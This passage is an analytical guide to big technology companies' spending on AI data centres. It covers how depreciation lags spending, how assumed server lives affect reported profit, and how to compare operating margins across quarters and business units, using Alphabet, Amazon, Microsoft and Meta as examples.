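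A quarterly report compares its balance sheet with the one from the previous December, not with the one from a year earlier. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for September 2025, for example, shows September 2025 beside December 2024. Measuring growth from one September to the next therefore takes two reports, and both need the same adjustments for leases and construction.

An analyst can also tell whether a company's capital is growing by comparing its spending with its depreciation. In the four quarters to September 2026, Alphabet spent $159.8 billion on property and equipment. Its quarterly depreciation rose from $5.6 billion to $8.4 billion over the year, so the total for the four quarters was between $22 billion and $34 billion. Net property therefore grew by roughly $126 billion to $137 billion, ignoring disposals, leases and unpaid bills.

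Alphabet's revenue grew 25%. For its net property to have grown no faster, the company would have had to start with more than $500 billion of it. But its total assets three months later were $595.3 billion, including cash, shares in other companies and money owed by customers. Even if half of those assets had been property, net property would have grown by more than 40%, and revenue per dollar of property would have fallen by about an eighth.

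Depreciation is a second check, because companies don't depreciate a data centre until it is ready for use. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49%. This suggests that its capital in use grew about twice as fast as revenue, but less than half as fast as capital spending, which rose 114%. Depreciation is an imperfect measure because it also depends on the assets' useful lives and the mix of servers and buildings.

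The same appears to be true of the four companies together. Fitzgerald puts their total capital spending to date at over $2 trillion, including more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If they spent at least as much in the last quarter of 2025 as in the third, they spent about $630 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. That would add around 45% to everything they had bought before, including machines they scrapped long ago. Their combined revenue grew 18%. Some of the new capital is still under construction, but it would take an enormous amount of unfinished building to close the gap between the two growth rates.

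So these companies are using more capital per dollar of revenue, unlike in Case A, where capital and revenue grow together. Any productivity gain has to come from savings elsewhere large enough to cover the cost of the extra capital.

### Joint ventures, leases and commitments

Some of the capital a company uses never appears in its headline capital spending, or appears years after the company has agreed to pay for it. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects, in Texas and Louisiana, that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will contribute about $8 billion and lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even that $8 billion will count as capital spending. If Meta had built the projects alone, the full $41 billion would have counted, which is nearly 30% of the capital spending it expects in 2026.

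None of that is capital in use yet, so leaving it out of the current figure is correct. Once the leases begin, Meta will be using whole data centres. If they are short operating leases, its balance sheet will show only the payments due under them, which are a fraction of what the data centres cost, just as the three-year lease on the $100 server appeared as $57.

Only some of Microsoft's third-party capacity counts as capital spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". If late delivery lowers the forecast, at least some of this capacity must count as capital spending when it arrives, presumably as finance leases. Capacity under ordinary service contracts never does. The comparable figure should include capacity under both types of contract, but only once it has arrived and is in use.

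Alphabet's commitments are the largest of all. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports three amounts from its quarterly filing. Alphabet has committed to purchases of $924.4 billion, signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet begun, and given guarantees worth $98.5 billion on other companies' data centres and power equipment. The $152 billion figure Alphabet gave investors covers "pre-commencement leases and other obligations", so about $21 billion of it is for obligations other than those leases.

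Alphabet's purchase commitments equal more than four and a half years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. They include chips and servers, which will become capital when Alphabet receives them, but also electricity and video rights, which won't add to its data centres. Counting the whole $924.4 billion as capital today would add about $1.80 of capital per dollar of yearly revenue, even though the purchases haven't yet produced any revenue.

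The leases will bring capital into use once they start. Alphabet may never pay anything on the guarantees, because it owes money only if the tenants of those data centres fail to pay. The buildings are capital for the companies that use them, so also adding them to Alphabet's capital stock would count them twice.

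## Correcting profits for depreciation

An operating margin depends on how much depreciation a company charges. The large cloud companies use the straight-line method, in which they charge the same amount in every year of an asset's useful life, as in the $100 server example.

This method can make current profit look better in two ways. First, depreciation lags spending. Unfinished data centres add nothing to depreciation yet, and most of a fast-growing company's equipment is new, so the income statement includes only a small part of what the company has spent, even if every estimate is right. Second, the yearly charge depends on the useful life the company assumes, and is half as large if the company assumes six years instead of three.

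### How growth delays depreciation

Suppose a company's spending grows at a steady continuous rate g and everything it buys lasts L years. If it now spends C a year, then s years ago it was spending C × e^(−gs) a year. Each dollar adds 1/L to yearly depreciation until it is L years old. Adding up the last L years of purchases and dividing by C gives:

> depreciation ÷ capital spending = (1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ e^(−gs) ds = (1 − e^(−gL)) / (gL)

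By Fitzgerald's tally, the four largest spenders' combined capital spending was 84% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The continuous growth rate, g, is the natural logarithm of 1.84, or 0.61. With a six-year asset life, gL is 3.66 and the ratio of depreciation to capital spending is 0.27, so the income statement shows 27 cents of depreciation for every dollar of capital spending in the same period.

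| Yearly growth of spending | Depreciation per dollar spent, six-year servers | Depreciation per dollar spent, thirty-year buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $0.61 | $0.18 |
| 40% | $0.43 | $0.10 |
| 84% | $0.27 | $0.05 |

At 84% growth, 47% of the equipment the company is still depreciating (by cost) is less than a year old, compared with 17% if spending were level. Buildings take much longer than servers to show up in costs, and reach the first row only after thirty years of level spending.

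Construction adds to the delay. If a company pays for servers six months before it switches them on, the 27 cents drops to 20 cents, because today's depreciation reflects the company's spending six months ago.

Alphabet's actual ratio is lower still, at 16 cents per dollar in the third quarter. With Alphabet's mix of 65% servers and 35% data centres, the formula gives 19 cents at 84% growth, or 14 cents with a six-month wait. The match is close partly by luck, because Alphabet's spending grew more slowly a few years ago and not all its buildings last thirty years.

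### When spending stops growing

Suppose a company with revenue of $100 spends $40 this year on servers that last six years, after years of 84% annual growth in that spending. Its depreciation this year is $10.70. If spending then stays at $40 a year, depreciation keeps rising for six more years, because each year's $40 of new servers replaces a much smaller batch reaching the end of its life.

| Years after spending levels off | Depreciation | Revenue growth needed that year to hold the margin |
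|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.70 | |
| 1 | $17.10 | 60% |
| 2 | $23.30 | 36% |
| 3 | $29.20 | 25% |
| 4 | $34.40 | 18% |
| 5 | $38.30 | 12% |
| 6 | $40.00 | 4% |

Depreciation ends up nearly four times as high. If running costs stay at the same share of revenue, revenue has to grow by an average of 25% a year to restore the original margin. Even with steady 25% growth, the margin would be about four percentage points lower in the second and third years before it recovered. With revenue growth of 12% a year, depreciation would reach 20% of revenue after six years, and the margin would be almost ten points lower.

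If spending had been growing at 40% a year instead of 84%, depreciation would start at $17.20, and average revenue growth of 15% would be enough. A company that spends more steadily has a smaller rise in depreciation still to come.

Alphabet also spends about 40% of its revenue on property and equipment. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion, more than its operating income before depreciation of $48.9 billion. If depreciation rose to match that spending and nothing else changed, Alphabet would make a small operating loss. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the new equipment should bring in revenue and Alphabet will depreciate the buildings over decades. But maintaining today's 32% margin depends on revenue that the new equipment has yet to generate.

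Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, cites forecasts that the four companies' combined depreciation could pass $430 billion a year within five years. That figure looks low. If the four held their spending at $730 billion a year, the middle of their 2026 range, and put 65% of it into servers depreciated over six years, depreciation on servers alone would reach about $475 billion a year after six years. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

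### What a different useful life does to profit

Here is $100 billion of servers depreciated over three different lives. The last row adds a 10% capital charge.

| | Six years | Four years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $16.7bn | $25.0bn | $33.3bn |
| Total depreciation | $100bn | $100bn | $100bn |
| Value in the accounts after three years | $50bn | $25bn | $0 |
| First-year cost, with the capital charge | $26.7bn | $35.0bn | $43.3bn |

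Depreciating servers over a longer life moves some of their cost into later years without reducing the total. But while a company is growing fast, it always has a larger batch of new servers to which the lower annual charge applies.

The choice of asset life can also determine whether a margin rises or falls. In Case B of the earlier example, a company bought expensive equipment to save on running costs, and its operating margin rose from 30% to 32% with a six-year life. With the same machines, staff and customers but a four-year life, the margin falls from 25% to 22%, and the productivity loss is 10% instead of 5%.

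When a company changes an asset's useful life, it spreads the value left in the accounts over the remaining years and doesn't correct past profits. After three years of a six-year life, the $100 server has $50 of value left. If the company then cuts the total life to four years, it charges the whole $50 in the next year. If it extends the life to eight years, the charge drops to $10 a year for the remaining five. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, considers this treatment a bigger problem for investors than the honesty of the estimates, because a year's depreciation can then include corrections for earlier years.

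Cooper's other concern is that US rules let a company depreciate a complex asset as a single item, while international rules require separate lives for its significant parts. Suppose a $100 data centre consists of a $60 shell that lasts thirty years and $40 of cooling and power equipment that lasts ten. Separate lives give depreciation of $6 a year for the first ten years. A single average life of 22 years gives $4.55, so early profits look better even if the company has not overestimated how long any part lasts.

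### How the companies have changed their estimates

Since 2020 the four companies have mostly lengthened the periods over which they depreciate their servers. The table lists the main changes, and its last column gives the first-year effect that each company disclosed.

| Company | Start | Change | Effect on operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2020 | Servers from three years to four | +$2.7bn |
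| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers from four to five, networking from five to six | +$3.6bn |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers from five to six | +$3.2bn |
| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking from six to five | −$1.4bn |
| Alphabet | January 2021 | Servers from three to four, some networking from three to five | +$2.6bn |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers from four to six, networking from five to six | +$3.9bn |
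| Microsoft | July 2020 | Servers from three to four, networking from two to four | +$2.7bn |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking from four to six | +$3.7bn |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Data centres and offices from 15 to 25 | "minimal" |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking to five and a half, from four to five | +$2.9bn |

Amazon cut the estimated useful life of servers in the same month that Meta extended it. Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of technology, especially in AI. Hudson Labs, a financial research service, estimates that the cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation and reduced its net income by $1.0 billion in 2025. Meta's extension was worth almost 4% of its estimated pre-tax profit for the year, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Meta later put the gain in net income at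 $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

Even that figure understates the benefit, because Meta calculated it only for equipment already in service at the end of 2024, according to the filing text in Hudson Labs' summary. It leaves out servers installed during 2025, which also got the longer life. An analyst who subtracts only the disclosed amount from profit will correct too little, and the error will grow each year as new machines replace old ones.

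Amazon cut the useful life of part of its equipment to five years and Meta raised its figure to five and a half, so the two companies ended up with similar estimates. Cooper also points out that a useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can properly choose different lives for the same chip. A company that rents chips to outsiders may have to replace them sooner than one that uses them to rank its own adverts.

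If a company plans to sell its machines early, it should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates. A $100 server that a company expects to sell for $50 after three years costs $16.67 a year in depreciation, the same as one it keeps for six years and scraps.

Microsoft's extension of the useful life of its buildings, which took effect in July 2026, is the largest in years. Microsoft expects it to add little to operating income in the first year, and the bigger effect is on reported capital spending. A fifteen-year lease covers all of a fifteen-year life but only 60% of a twenty-five-year one, so more of Microsoft's future data centre leases will count as operating leases, which its capital spending figure excludes. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft's spending forecast for calendar 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion as a result, although its underlying plans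 did not change.

The September 2026 quarter was the first under the new useful lives. Microsoft's capital spending that quarter, at 49% of revenue, is therefore not fully comparable with the 45% of a year earlier, and the true increase was probably larger.

### Microsoft's margin with shorter server lives

Microsoft publishes enough data for an analyst to try correcting its profits for depreciation. In the year to June 2026 it had revenue of $331.8 billion, operating income of a little over $155 billion (a margin of 47%) and depreciation of $34.3 billion. Its annual report lists a useful life of two to six years for servers and network equipment, and $215.9 billion of servers, network equipment and software at cost, up from $132.8 billion a year earlier.

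Microsoft's report doesn't split depreciation by type of asset, so the server part is an estimate. Buildings, leasehold improvements and furniture would account for about $12 billion if they were all in use and had the longest lives Microsoft allows. That leaves $22 billion for servers, network equipment and software. If all of that $22 billion reflects a six-year life, a four-year life would raise the charge by half, and a three-year life would double it.

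| Server life | Extra depreciation | Operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | | $155bn | 47% |
| Four years | $11bn | $144bn | 43% |
| Three years | $22bn | $133bn | 40% |

The extra charge is too high to the extent that some servers already have shorter lives, or are old enough to be fully depreciated under a shorter life. It is too low if many of the buildings were unfinished, because then more of the $34.3 billion belonged to servers. A sixth of the average cost of the servers, network equipment and software over the year is $29 billion, and using that figure instead gives margins of 42% and 38%.

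Even depreciating its short-lived assets over three years would leave Microsoft very profitable, helped by its large software business. The delay between spending and depreciation matters more than the asset life. In the September 2026 quarter, Microsoft spent about 37% of its revenue on short-lived assets, while its total depreciation in the year to June was 10% of revenue. If revenue stayed level and Microsoft kept spending 37% of it on these assets for six years, depreciation on them would also reach 37% of revenue. Revenue has to grow a lot to prevent that, whichever asset life is right.

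### The argument that three years is enough

In late 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, called the longer asset lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that companies should not be lengthening the lives of the chips they own if Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, releases a much better one every two or three years.

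Companies publish their estimates of server life along with the effect on profit, so "fraud" is a poor description of them. Burry's figure of $176 billion over three years is easier to defend. Shortening the assumed life from six years to three adds $16.7 billion of depreciation a year for each $100 billion of servers less than three years old, so about $350 billion of such servers would produce his figure. Older servers would reduce the total, because under a three-year life they would have no depreciation left. At Alphabet's mix of servers and buildings, the four companies' spending in 2026 alone would include about $475 billion of servers. Burry's figure therefore now looks too low if three years is the right life, but it is far too high if five years is right, because each $100 billion of servers would then add only $3.3 billion a year.

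In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026), the investment firm Research Affiliates uses rental prices to estimate that an AI chip has an economic life of about three years. Hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip that many cloud companies rent out, fell from a peak near $8 in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. The firm assumes that customers rent each chip 60% of the time, then subtracts operating costs, five-year straight-line depreciation and an 8% capital charge from the rental income. The chip's economic life ends when the result turns negative.

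Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, reports that an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137% on its book value at the start of that year. In its fourth year it lost $4,400. The profit and return figures imply that the chip cost about $33,000.

The fourth-year loss would disappear if the hourly rent were 84 cents higher, since at 60% use each extra dollar of hourly rent brings in $5,256 a year. The falling price series also combines two different markets. The price below $1 is a spot price, for capacity rented out on the open market at short notice, while the rental index and the big cloud companies' on-demand rates were still between $2 and $3 in December 2025. That gap is more than enough to determine whether a four-year-old chip makes a profit or a loss. The second-year profit also depends on the rent used, since it requires more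 than $8 an hour, a price from the height of the chip shortage.

A chip can still be useful after it stops earning its full cost. By the fourth year the company has already paid for the chip, so switching it off would lose money as long as the rent covers electricity and other running costs. Research Affiliates accepts that such chips stay in service. The accounting life is the period of expected use, so Research Affiliates' calculation doesn't show that a six-year life is wrong, but it does suggest that a chip earns most of its money early.

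### Why a six-year life can still flatter profit

Suppose a $100 server lasts six years, but the cash it earns after running costs falls by 30% each year because newer machines push down rental prices. To give its owner a 10% return, it has to earn $42.85 in the first year and only about $7 in the sixth. At any time, the server is worth what a buyer who also wanted a 10% return would pay for its remaining earnings.

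| End of year | Value in the accounts | Value of remaining earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83 | $67 |
| 2 | $67 | $44 |
| 3 | $50 | $27 |
| 4 | $33 | $15 |
| 5 | $17 | $7 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |

The server loses $33 of its value in the first year, but straight-line depreciation charges only $17. Burry's critics would therefore be right about the server's useful life, but he would still be right that profits are too high while the fleet is young. A company could fix this by charging more depreciation in the early years. Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that depreciation should ideally follow the timing of the asset's benefits. If the company doesn't do this, an analyst can approximate it by depreciating servers over four years, which leaves $25 of value after three years, compared with $27 in the example.

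A shorter economic life also reduces how much of this spending adds to the capital stock. Research Affiliates calculates that, with a three-year life, only about $215 billion of a projected $650 billion of capital spending in 2026 would be a net addition, and the rest would replace hardware that had lost its value. This overstates replacement, because it applies a chip's life to spending that includes longer-lived buildings. Still, if chips lose value faster than the accounts assume, the capital stock has grown more slowly than the balance sheet suggests, and each dollar of it costs more per year in depreciation.

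### Evidence that older chips keep working

The usual reply to Burry is that chips move to less demanding work as they age. *GPU Useful Life* describes a new chip first training AI models, which needs the fastest hardware, then running finished models for users, and finally doing batch jobs that can wait for a free machine, such as sorting documents overnight. The analysis puts a chip's useful life at five years, with little value in the fifth and sixth years.

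As part of its evidence, the analysis cites the chip lifespans that specialist AI cloud companies assume: six years at CoreWeave, five at Lambda and four at Nebius. It gives these figures extra weight because such companies have no older business whose profits could mask the loss if their chips wear out early. But a company whose profits and borrowing depend on its chips also has a strong reason to choose a long lifespan.

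Better software can raise the output of an old chip. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate from the research firm Alpine Macro that software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point in November 2026, according to Rajgopal. Amazon's Andy Jassy told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and networking equipment last five to six years. This is useful evidence of how long equipment lasts, but a faster old chip still loses value if new ones do the same work for much less money. Rajgopal thinks working old chips are not proof that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

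Meta has decided to keep some of its non-AI servers for seven years, although its accounts assume five and a half years for most servers. But it did so because memory chips were scarce, and non-AI servers become outdated more slowly than AI chips. Scarcity also keeps rents and resale prices up, so evidence from a shortage makes the useful lives of equipment look longer than they may turn out to be.

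Limited electricity could shorten chips' useful lives. Research Affiliates points out that a data centre with a fixed power supply can double its computing by replacing its chips with ones that do twice as much work per watt. The old chips may still earn more than they cost to run, but new chips would do more computing with the same power. A company in that position would retire the old chips early or move them somewhere with spare electricity.

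Nobody has long experience with fleets of this kind. Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software grew by a net $83 billion in the year to June 2026, so at least 38% of them, by cost, were less than a year old. Machines that new provide almost no evidence of whether they will still be worth running in their sixth year. The evidence so far fits a working life of five or six years, with most of the money earned in the early years, but it is weaker for the newest AI chips than for ordinary servers.

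### Signs that a useful life is wrong

Early retirement is the clearest sign that a company has assumed too long a life for its equipment. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, Amazon decided to retire some equipment early and took about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges. The newsletter Deep Quarry adds that Amazon expected the same decision to reduce operating income by another $0.6 billion in 2025. Both amounts are separate from the cost of shortening the assumed life of other equipment from six years to five. Cooper warns that companies may leave losses on disposal out of the adjusted profits they present to investors. An analyst should deduct these losses, because they are depreciation that the company should have charged earlier.

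Write-downs are a weaker test than they seem, because US rules make them rare. A company must write equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and selling it, undiscounted for time, is less than its value in the accounts. Suppose a server is valued at $50 after three years and should earn $18 a year for three more. The total is $54, so the company writes nothing down, although an investor who wants a 10% return would pay only about $45 for those earnings. At $16 a year the total is $48, and the company must write the server down to its market value. The test usually covers a whole group of assets, so old servers that would fail on their own can pass if they are grouped with profitable new ones. A large write-down therefore appears only after reported profits have been too high for years.

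Idle chips are an earlier warning, especially if older ones sit unused while the company keeps buying new ones. Companies don't publish chip usage by age, so outsiders must rely on rents and used prices. Rajgopal treats a large gap between a chip's value in the accounts and its resale price as a warning sign, but not proof. Few used AI chips are sold, and a chip can be worth more to the company running it than to any buyer. If rents fell below the running costs of a four-year-old chip and stayed there, that would be much stronger evidence, because the owner would have no reason to keep it switched on.

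The accounts would also show the opposite error, in which companies set servers' lives too short and so understated past profits. Companies would still be running many fully depreciated servers, so the accounts would show servers with a high original cost but little yearly depreciation. Microsoft's overall figures have a gap of this kind. Even with the longest lives it allows, its property and equipment should have produced about $41 billion of depreciation in the year to June 2026, but it charged $34.3 billion. Old machines that are still running could explain some of the gap. Assets that Microsoft had paid for but not yet put to use probably explain more, because its property and equipment grew by more than half that year.

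## Comparing margins across quarters and business units

Alphabet's underlying operating margin fell from 33.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to 31.8% in the third quarter of 2026. The 33.9% figure, from VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary*, excludes a $3.5 billion European Commission fine. With the fine included, the 2025 margin was 30.5%, and Telecompaper's *Google net profit falls in Q3 as AI costs mount* described the change from 30.5% to 31.8% as an improvement.

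To avoid this mistake, an analyst chooses which margin to use, removes one-off items from both quarters, and then compares the whole company with its business units.

### Choosing a margin

Gross margin is the best measure of whether a service has become cheaper to deliver. But it leaves out research and development (R&D), where companies usually book the cost of training AI models. In the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's gross margin rose by nearly two points to 60%, while its R&D spending rose 42%. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief attributed the rise in R&D spending to pay and depreciation. The operating margin, which is calculated after deducting R&D, fell from about 32.1% to 31.6%. Most of a $2.1 billion charge for share-based pay at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, was in that R&D figure. Without the charge, the operating margin would have risen by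 1.3 points, still less than the gross margin did.

Some analysts prefer a margin before depreciation because a company can't raise it by choosing a longer useful life, but this margin rises whenever a company replaces rented services or labour with its own equipment. In the earlier server example, buying the server instead of taking an operating lease raises the operating margin from 14% to 27% and the margin before depreciation from 14% to 60%. In Case B, the margin before depreciation rose from 40% to 52% although productivity fell.

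The margin before depreciation is still useful next to the operating margin, because the gap between them is depreciation as a share of revenue. Leaving out the 2025 fine, Alphabet's margin before depreciation fell 1.1 points, from 39.4% to 38.3%, while its operating margin fell 2.1 points. Depreciation therefore accounts for about half of the decline in operating margin, and the rest came from other costs growing faster than revenue.

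At Amazon, the choice of margin doubles the size of an improvement. Using the accounts in Amazon (2025) and leaving out special charges, the margin before depreciation rose by two points between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 19.4% to 21.4%. The operating margin rose by only one, from 11.0% to 12.0%. (Amazon's depreciation line also includes leased assets and video content.)

The operating margin is the best choice for the main comparison, since it includes R&D and depreciation as well as the direct costs.

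### Removing one-off items

One-off items are costs or gains that have little to do with how well the business ran in that quarter, such as a fine or a round of severance payments. The table shows third-quarter operating margins before and after removing them.

| | 2025, reported | 2025, adjusted | 2026, reported | 2026, adjusted | Adjusted change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 30.5% | 33.9% | 31.8% | 31.8–32.6% | −2.1 to −1.3 |
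| Amazon | 9.7% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 13.9% | +1.9 |
| Microsoft | 48.9% | 48.9% | 49.8% | 49.8% | +0.9 |
| Meta | 40.1% | 40.1% | 20.1% | 35.4% | −4.7 |

Alphabet's adjusted margin for 2026 is a range because of two more European fines under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. Rijo reports that Alphabet's filing records a $1.0 billion charge for them. If the whole charge fell in the third quarter, the adjusted margin was 32.6%.

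The same filing shows that in 2026 Alphabet paid an older European fine of $5.2 billion over Google's Android phone software. An analyst shouldn't add this one back to 2026 profit, because Alphabet already charged it against profit in 2018.

It is debatable whether fines are one-off items for a company that gets them this often. Together, the $3.5 billion and the $1.0 billion equal about 0.8% of Alphabet's revenue over the five quarters to September 2026. An analyst could treat that as a normal cost of business and subtract 0.8 points from every quarter's adjusted margin, which would not change the size of the decline.

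Meta's operating margin halved between the 2025 and 2026 quarters, mostly because of a $9.89 billion legal charge. Without the charge, it still fell by almost five percentage points. Total costs rose 68%, or 36% without the charge, while revenue rose only 26%. Net income is misleading here because tax took 87% of Meta's pre-tax profit in the 2025 quarter and 24% in the 2026 quarter. As a result, net income more than tripled while operating income fell by 37%.

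Amazon's reported margin rose by 4.2 points, but more than half of that rise came from charges that had lowered the earlier quarter's margin: $1.8 billion of severance and a $2.5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. Amazon's release for the 2026 quarter mentions no such charges.

The earlier date of Prime Day in 2026 needs a different correction. Amazon estimates that sales growth would have been about four points higher without the move, which is about $7 billion. If Amazon had made those sales in the third quarter of 2026, its margin would have been 13.4% with no profit on them, or 13.7% at its usual retail margin. Either way, the timing of Prime Day explains some of the remaining 1.9 points.

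Microsoft adjusts its results for its investments in OpenAI, but that affects only net income, so its operating margin needs no correction.

### Microsoft's gross and operating margins

Microsoft's gross margin fell year on year in the September 2026 quarter, but its operating margin rose. 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)Q1营收同比增长19%至近923亿美元 Azure收入大增48%* (2026) gives a gross margin of 67.8% for the quarter. Gross profit grew 17% and revenue 19%, so the gross margin must have been about 69% a year earlier. The operating margin rose because combined spending on R&D, sales and administration grew only 6%, falling from about 20% of revenue to 18%.

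According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call, the gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure and online office software, fell to 66%. Managers attributed the fall to a shift in sales towards Azure, partly offset by better margins on Azure's own products. A year earlier, when the margin was 68%, Microsoft said that the expansion of its AI infrastructure and growing use of AI features had reduced it, while efficiency gains in Azure and its office software had helped. Growing use can reduce the margin because a customer on a fixed subscription who uses more AI costs Microsoft more without paying more.

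Microsoft doesn't publish a margin for Azure, so outsiders can't check how much Azure's products have improved. But Microsoft's forecast for the December 2026 quarter suggests that the direct costs of its services are still reducing its gross margin. The company expects those costs to rise 26–27% and revenue to rise 18–19%, which implies a gross margin of about 66%, down from 68% in the December 2025 quarter (Moo Live, *Microsoft Q2 FY2026 earnings conference call*).

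### When a unit improves and the company doesn't

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's reported margin rose from 34.6% to 38.7%. Google Cloud's rose from 23.7% to 36.2%, a figure also given in Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026). But Alphabet's adjusted margin fell.

A company's margin is the average of its units' margins, weighted by revenue. It changes when a unit's own margin changes, and also when a unit with an unusually high or low margin becomes a bigger part of the company. To measure this second effect, called the mix effect, an analyst multiplies the change in the cloud unit's share of revenue by the difference between its old margin and the old margin of the rest of the company. The remaining change in the company's margin is the sum of the changes in the two parts' own margins, each multiplied by that part's new share of revenue.

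| Change in operating margin, in points | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Mix | −1.1 | +1.2 to +1.5 |
| Cloud unit's own margin | +3.0 | −0.3 to +0.9 |
| Everything else | −4.0 | −0.3 to +0.6 |
| Total, after removing one-off items | −2.1 | +1.9 |

Google Cloud grew from 15% of Alphabet's revenue to 24%. That shift hurt Alphabet's margin, because a year earlier Cloud's margin was only 23.7%, compared with 35.7% for the rest of the company. Cloud's margin is now higher than that of the rest, so if both margins hold steady, further growth in Cloud's share of revenue will raise Alphabet's margin.

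The four points lost elsewhere matter more. Xinhua reports that revenue at Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, grew 11%. But its profit after Alphabet's central costs fell from $32.5 billion, excluding the 2025 fine, to $31.5 billion. If the $1.0 billion charge for the newer fines was booked in the quarter, profit before fines was flat. Losses at Other Bets, Alphabet's experimental businesses, also grew, from $1.4 billion to about $2.1 billion.

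The ranges for Amazon come from its $1.8 billion severance charge in 2025. Amazon said all three of its units bore some of the charge, but its release didn't give the split. AWS's comparable margin was 34.6% if it bore none of the charge and 40% if it bore all of it, in which case its margin has since fallen. The true figure is presumably in between, which would make the rise at AWS smaller than four points once the charge is excluded.

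The mix effect hardly depends on the split. AWS grew from 18% to 23% of Amazon's revenue, and that shift accounts for at least three-fifths of the company's adjusted margin improvement. Amazon's margin would have risen by more than a percentage point even if no part of the company had become more profitable.

Microsoft's operating margin rose by 0.9 points even though its main unit's margin fell slightly. In 2026 the company began to report only two units: Agents and Infra, which combines Azure with its office software, and Devices and Consumer. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) gives Agents and Infra an operating income of $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion, a margin of 53%, slightly lower than a year earlier. But Agents and Infra grew 25% while the less profitable Devices and Consumer shrank by 3%, and this change in mix accounted for about 0.8 points of Microsoft's gain.

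### Costs that the cloud unit doesn't bear

A unit's margin also depends on which costs the company assigns to it. Google Cloud's revenue includes sales of access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. But Alphabet doesn't assign the cost of developing its general AI models to its units. It reports that cost centrally, along with other shared AI research and some corporate overheads.

In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's units had a combined operating profit of $35.7 billion, but the company's was $31.2 billion because about $4.5 billion of costs, or 4.4% of revenue, were held centrally rather than assigned to a unit. If Google Cloud had borne a share of those costs in proportion to its revenue, its margin would have been 19% instead of 24%. When a company spends more on training models and books the cost centrally, the cloud unit's margin can rise while the company's falls.

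The operating incomes of Amazon's three units add up to the company's total, so AWS's figure must include its part of Amazon's shared costs. This means its margin is not directly comparable with Google Cloud's, which is 2.5 points lower on the published figures. The real gap is probably larger.

Depreciation is harder to divide than salaries, because the same machines can serve several units. Suppose Search and Cloud each use 40% of a data centre that costs $100 million a year in depreciation, and the remaining 20% is idle. If the company splits the cost in proportion to usage, each unit is charged $50 million. Search then starts using the idle machines to write answers with AI. It now uses 60% of the data centre and is charged $60 million, while Cloud is charged $40 million. Cloud's margin goes up, although it serves the same customers with the same machines.

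Moving $1 billion of quarterly depreciation to another unit would raise AWS's margin by 2.2 points and Google Cloud's by 3.3, without increasing either company's total profit. An analyst who sees a unit's margin jump should check whether the company has changed how it divides costs, and whether the other units' margins fell at the same time.

### Sales of Google's own chips

Google Cloud's business mix is changing too, because Alphabet has begun selling its TPU chips as complete systems as well as renting them out. An analyst on the July 2026 earnings call asked how this would affect Cloud's revenue and margin (Statementdog, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

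When Alphabet rents out a chip, it spreads the revenue and depreciation over years, but when it sells one, it records the full price and cost at once and keeps no equipment on its books. Suppose a system costs $100 to make. If Alphabet rents it out on the same terms as the server in the earlier example, it earns $50 of revenue a year at an operating margin of 27% and ties up $100 of capital at the start. If Alphabet sells it for $125, it records all of that revenue immediately at a margin of 20% and ties up money only until the buyer pays. A shift from renting to selling would therefore raise revenue growth and lower the margin, even though productivity had not changed.

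The effect of chip system sales on Cloud's reported margin depends on how much Alphabet earns on them. Suppose they made up $3 billion of Cloud's $30.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter. The rest of Cloud would have earned a 38% margin if the chip systems earned 20%, but less than 35% if they earned 50%. In the second case, Cloud's rental business would be doing worse than Cloud's published margin of 36.2% suggests.

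There is no sign yet that chip sales have lowered Google Cloud's margin. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by $5.9 billion and its operating income by $2.3 billion, or 39 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, slightly above its average margin. These figures would also fit a high margin on the chips. The safest approach is to remove chip systems from both revenue and profit before comparing Google Cloud with AWS or with its own past, if Alphabet publishes enough data. One large delivery can distort a single quarter, because a customer who buys a system doesn't keep paying for it as a renter does.

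### Looking at more than two quarters

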